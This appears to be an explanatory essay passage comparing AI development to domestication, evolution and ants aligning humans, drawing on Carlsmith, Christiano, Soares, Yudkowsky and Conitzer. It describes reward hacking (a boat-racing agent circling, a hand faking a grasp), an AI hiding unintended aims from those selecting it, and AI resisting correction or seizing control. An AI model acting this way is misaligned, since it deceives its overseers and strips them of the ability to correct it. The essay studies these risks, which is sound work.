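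In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives. A language model then used each transcript to answer a social survey as that person would. It matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own two weeks later. This is impressive, but surveys ask about settled opinions, which are easier to predict than whether someone will report a suspicious AI to her employer. Knowing about people also doesn't always help to influence them, since personal details added very little in the persuasion experiments.

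An AI also can't examine people as closely as people can examine an AI. It can't rerun a conversation with the same person in the same state of mind, or see thoughts she never expresses. Researchers in Texas reported in 2023 that they could use brain scans to recover the gist of a story someone was hearing. Each volunteer first had to spend about 16 hours in the scanner, and could spoil the result by thinking about something else.

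Gorillas can't read the notes of the people who study them, but AI can learn from people's written plans for overseeing it, including papers about tests and monitors. Developers can leave such papers out of the training data, though a model that searches the web may still find them.

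## When the weaker side builds the stronger

Critics often object that comparisons with ants, apes and children leave out the most important fact about AI, which is that the people whose plans it might read also build it. Its builders choose what it learns from, which behavior its training rewards, what jobs it does and whether to build it at all. Apes did not design the first humans, ants did not train the people who build dams, and children did not make their parents.

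Carlsmith raises an objection to his own comparison with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees did nothing deliberate to steer human evolution, he writes, whereas people will control many aspects of the process that produces AI. In a footnote, he leaves open whether this control will be enough to get the outcomes people want.

A builder can succeed in making something more capable than itself. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who had programmed it. Samuel could get what he wanted from a stronger player because the rules of draughts define exactly what counts as winning, but nobody has a comparable definition of success for a task like advising a government.

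### What a builder can control

Developers can try to control an AI's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. They might build a system that is excellent at one kind of cancer research but poor at hacking and persuasion. They can also limit what a system can access and what it would gain by misbehaving. In Carlsmith's example, an employer hires Bob, a contractor who cares only about his own income. The employer pays him for his work, keeps him out of the company's bank account and relies on the law to deter theft. Chimpanzees could do nothing like this with early humans. However, the arrangement becomes less secure as Bob gets better at hacking and avoiding detection, and Carlsmith expects strong incentives to make AI systems more capable. Developers would then depend more on getting the objectives right.

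People who build an AI may mistakenly reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment, an AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-racing course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another AI, whose trainers rated its attempts to grasp an object, learned to hold its hand where it only appeared to be grasping the object. Such faults are usually easy to fix in weak systems with simple tasks. But people want advanced AI partly because it can find solutions they wouldn't think of, so they can't foresee every way it might depart from their intentions.

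Training can also go wrong when the reward is right. Suppose developers reward an AI for reaching the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The AI may learn to look for green arrows, and it will then walk past the exit of any maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Carlsmith also describes an experiment by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which simulated creatures could hide from predators in trees. The creatures evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave.

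A builder can therefore strongly influence how a mind forms without controlling what it becomes. Domestication and human evolution are partial precedents, but they suggest opposite conclusions.

### Wolves, foxes and dogs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will tend to make AI selfish. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation and some variants leave more offspring than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems in a competitive market to meet all three conditions. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that domestic dogs also met these conditions. Breeders decided which dogs reproduced, and many breeders favoured meek and obedient ones, so aggression towards people reduced a dog's chance of leaving offspring. In their view, AI is still domesticated in this sense, because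 people decide which systems to develop, release and discard.

Breeders can predict the effect of one round of selection with a simple equation:

R = h²S.

Here S is how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average in some trait, h² is the trait's heritability, and R is how far their offspring exceed that average. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing only the tamest in each generation. His colleague Lyudmila Trut estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how the foxes reacted to people. With h² at 0.35, parents that scored 10 points above average for tameness would have pups that scored about 3.5 points above it. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups eagerly sought human contact, and by the twentieth, 35% did.

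Belyaev's foxes are good evidence that deliberate selection can quickly change a creature's disposition. But the breeder was far more intelligent than the foxes, so they could not work out what he wanted and pretend to be tame. Breeders also select only for what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters".

They accept that an AI that understood how people were selecting it could hide the traits that counted against it, but they answer that only an already selfish AI would want to. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who has to explain where the selfishness comes from. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because an AI could acquire an unintended aim, as the maze-runner did, and would then have the same reason to hide that aim.

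Breeders have often had unpleasant surprises, since for most of history they knew nothing about genes. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps, but they withdrew it in 1970 because it contained too much of a natural poison. Domesticated animals can also be deliberately bred to be dangerous, as some fighting dogs are. Boudry and Friederich say AI would be dangerous in the same way if an army selected it for its ability to kill.

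Domesticated animals can also escape human control. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia more than 3,000 years ago, but they now breed without human supervision and sometimes kill sheep. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves and competed without supervision could become a grave danger.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) also thinks breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection. He imagines breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, and thinks they would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the most intelligent of the friendly humans carefully ran the programme from then on, he finds it plausible that it would break down only far beyond current human abilities.

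In this version the breeders become more intelligent along with the creatures they breed, which removes the main weakness of the comparison with dogs. But the approach works only if each generation is as friendly as it seems, because it will choose the next one. Christiano calls the conclusion tentative, and in the same essay he says there is a good chance that powerful AI will permanently take control from people.

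### Evolution and contraception

Soares and Yudkowsky prefer a comparison in which the shaping went wrong. In Clearer Thinking's interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says that developers grow AIs rather than craft them, and compares the process to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and so gave humans desires, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. People later used their intelligence to satisfy the same desires with biscuits and crisps, and to have sex without having children. The average woman had about five children in the 1960s and now has a little over two. Soares points out that if people cared about passing on their genes, they would compete for places in sperm banks as they do for university places.

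An observer of early humans could not have predicted this, because early humans would have reproduced successfully whether they cared about reproduction or only about things that happened to lead to it. Soares thinks the helpfulness of today's AI is equally uninformative about what it is pursuing, and that its strange behavior reveals more.

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, objects that anyone who learns from an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations should also learn from its good behaviour there. Bayes' rule helps to settle how much. Let A be the theory that an AI has the aims its developers wanted, and B the theory that it has other aims which usually lead to the same conduct. A test result E multiplies the odds of A against B by

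P(E | A) / P(E | B).

Suppose an AI would behave well in 99% of unfamiliar situations if A were true and in 90% if B were true. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.1 (0.99/0.90), while each failure cuts them to a tenth (0.01/0.10), so about 24 successes cancel one failure. Failures are therefore more informative, as Soares argues, but successes do add up, as Carlsmith argues. These figures apply only if the tests are independent and the AI doesn't recognise them.

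Training is also more deliberate than natural selection. Evolution had no purpose, so nothing tried to correct people's desires when they invented contraceptives. Developers can look for unintended behavior, change the training and try again. Christiano adds that they can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, rather than shaping it only while it is weak and hoping that the result lasts. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't make early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human writing, so training can direct their motives toward those concepts. He acknowledges that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it.

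Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but think the differences make things worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, which would fit into 750 megabytes. That is too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so natural selection partly relied on the simpler solution of making people really care about honesty. Gradient descent has far more room. The 405 billion adjustable numbers in Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome if each is stored in two bytes. Training can therefore store a vast number of patterns for sounding honest and friendly, and has less need to produce a mind that really is honest or friendly.

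This argument depends on an account of why people became honest that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat as partly guesswork. It also gives no reason to think that training can't produce real concern if developers aim for it. The contraception example is limited too. There are more than eight billion people, so human desires have so far spread human genes extremely well, even though almost nobody has that as a goal. Soares can reply that contraception is recent and that more powerful technology could separate desires from reproduction completely.

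Human evolution shows that a process can produce minds whose aims differ from what it selected for. But evolution had no goal, so we can't infer from it how often a builder who has one, and who checks and corrects the result, would fail.

### If ants had trained people

Suppose developers solved this problem and made an AI that really tried to do what people want. Conitzer asks whether people would then know what to tell it. In his thought experiment, ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests. He agrees that this could never happen, and that humans build AI whereas ants did not build humans. He thinks neither point matters here because he is asking only what success would look like. By alignment he means that humans do what ants would want by the ants' own concepts, not what humans think is good for ants. He tells the story through seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve the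 ants.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and kill anteaters with spears. They help only with tasks that ants understand, and they never develop science. When the ants begin to die in large numbers, the humans don't know why and carry on with their work. An AI restricted to familiar human tasks could likewise miss a danger that it could have prevented.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom and feel great satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony, so they have covered much of the land with anteater farms. They release the anteaters beside the colonies and spear them at once, although some eat a lot of ants first. Researchers call this reward hacking and usually illustrate it with examples people can easily understand, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Ants could not have foreseen the farms or understood them afterwards.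 Conitzer suspects that people might similarly never know what a superintelligence had done to them.

In the next three memoirs, the humans work under restrictions that would prevent such schemes, and a fungus strikes the colonies. In one, the humans may study whatever they like in their spare time but must keep helping the ants in the old ways. They identify the fungus but do nothing about it. An AI could do the same if it learned by copying demonstrations, or if it were forbidden to act on theories people can't understand.

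Another group of humans is allowed to give advice but not to act, like an AI that only answers questions. Conitzer mentions "Scientist AI", a proposal of this kind by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The humans learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease to them. In the fifth memoir, humans are allowed to act on their own theories as long as ants would recognise the action. They steer infected ants away from the nest but aren't allowed to use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

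In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change what ants care about most. They have laboratories on Mars, watch for new diseases and plan to move the Earth to safety as the sun ages. But the Ant Hill is sacred, so they can't alter its structure or take ants into space. Conitzer finds it troubling to devote the whole universe to protecting one species on one planet. He also wonders whether the ants would have liked to spread to other planets, even if that meant living in slightly different hills.

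The seventh memoir is by an engineer who builds spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After much controversy, it has decided that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly. This resembles Russell's proposal for AI that is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand relativity would be a very different creature. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be following its own idea of what is good for ants.

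The failures in the memoirs differ in degree. The anteater farms may leave the ants worse off than they would be without humans. The fungus would presumably have reached the colonies anyway, so the restricted humans mostly fail to help. Conitzer allows that people might settle for such an outcome, provided they acknowledge what they are giving up.

### What alignment researchers may have in mind

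Conitzer doesn't conclude that alignment research is useless. He suggests that many researchers, even those worried about losing control, implicitly imagine AI much closer to people than people are to ants. He describes five possibilities, including that AI might surpass people only slightly, so that people could still follow its reasoning with effort and help, and that it might surpass them greatly but only in a few respects.

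An AI might also be a shallow imitator of people, good enough to be very effective but prone to occasional odd mistakes that reveal a lack of understanding. It could win through speed and scale, or gradually damage something that society depends on. An AI that isn't superintelligent might also be able to build one that is. People might then want to stop it from doing so, or ask it to help align its successor. Conitzer warns that it would probably know as little as people do about how things look to a superintelligence.

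In the last case, AI far surpasses people intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human. Conitzer compares such an AI to the philosopher Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room and never seen red. People would still have something to teach this AI, unlike the ants, who have little to tell their council.

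Conitzer thinks that aligning an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants may be "philosophy-complete". The term comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would solve every other problem in the class. To align a superintelligence really well, people might have to settle all the main questions in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and use them to fill the gaps in its instructions. But it might also discover that people ought to make way for a society of lizards, which people might not accept. Conitzer points out that when computer scientists believe they can't solve a problem efficiently, they look for methods that work reasonably well. He hopes people can do the same for alignment if they avoid a race and take their time.

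### Could people revise their instructions?

Unlike the ants in the memoirs, people can learn what a fungus is and change their instructions when something goes wrong. If Deutsch is right that people can in principle understand any explanation, they would not be in the ants' position permanently. Conitzer doubts that people could understand everything that matters, but they may not need to.

People can often judge a result without understanding how it came about. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still don't fully agree on how they work. A patient who knows no chemistry can benefit from a drug because researchers have tested it in a randomised trial. Christiano argues that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. Ants can't run a trial, so under the rule in the fifth memoir they don't get the antifungal drug. People could use a better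 rule that allows an AI to do things they don't understand if they can test the effects safely.

Tests like these reveal only the effects that somebody thinks to measure. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in 1961. Doctors and regulators then demanded much stricter tests, which they could do because the harm was limited and the company could not stop them. People could not correct a mistake that killed everyone or gave an AI permanent control.

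Learning also makes the seventh memoir less discouraging. An AI could teach people relativity and then ask what they want, instead of guessing what they would want if they understood it. People would change gradually as they learned, and they could decide at each stage whether to continue. However, an AI that chose what to teach, and in what order, would have a lot of influence over what they came to want.

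People can revise their instructions only if the AI accepts the revision. Carlsmith distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, which people would trust to run the future without accepting correction, from one that follows instructions and lets people change it or shut it down. A sovereign AI would need almost perfect values. If it treated people's present way of life as sacred, like the Ant Hill, it might defend that way of life against their later wishes.

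Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for AI that accepts correction, partly because this approach can tolerate more error. Such an AI doesn't need to share all of people's long-term goals, only to reject harmful options in the situations it actually meets. A program that labels photographs may work in strange ways and make mistakes no person would, but still be reliable enough to use. He is therefore more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AI with alien motives could be safe. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives to keep an AI smarter than people from seizing power, and he hopes people will soon no longer need to.
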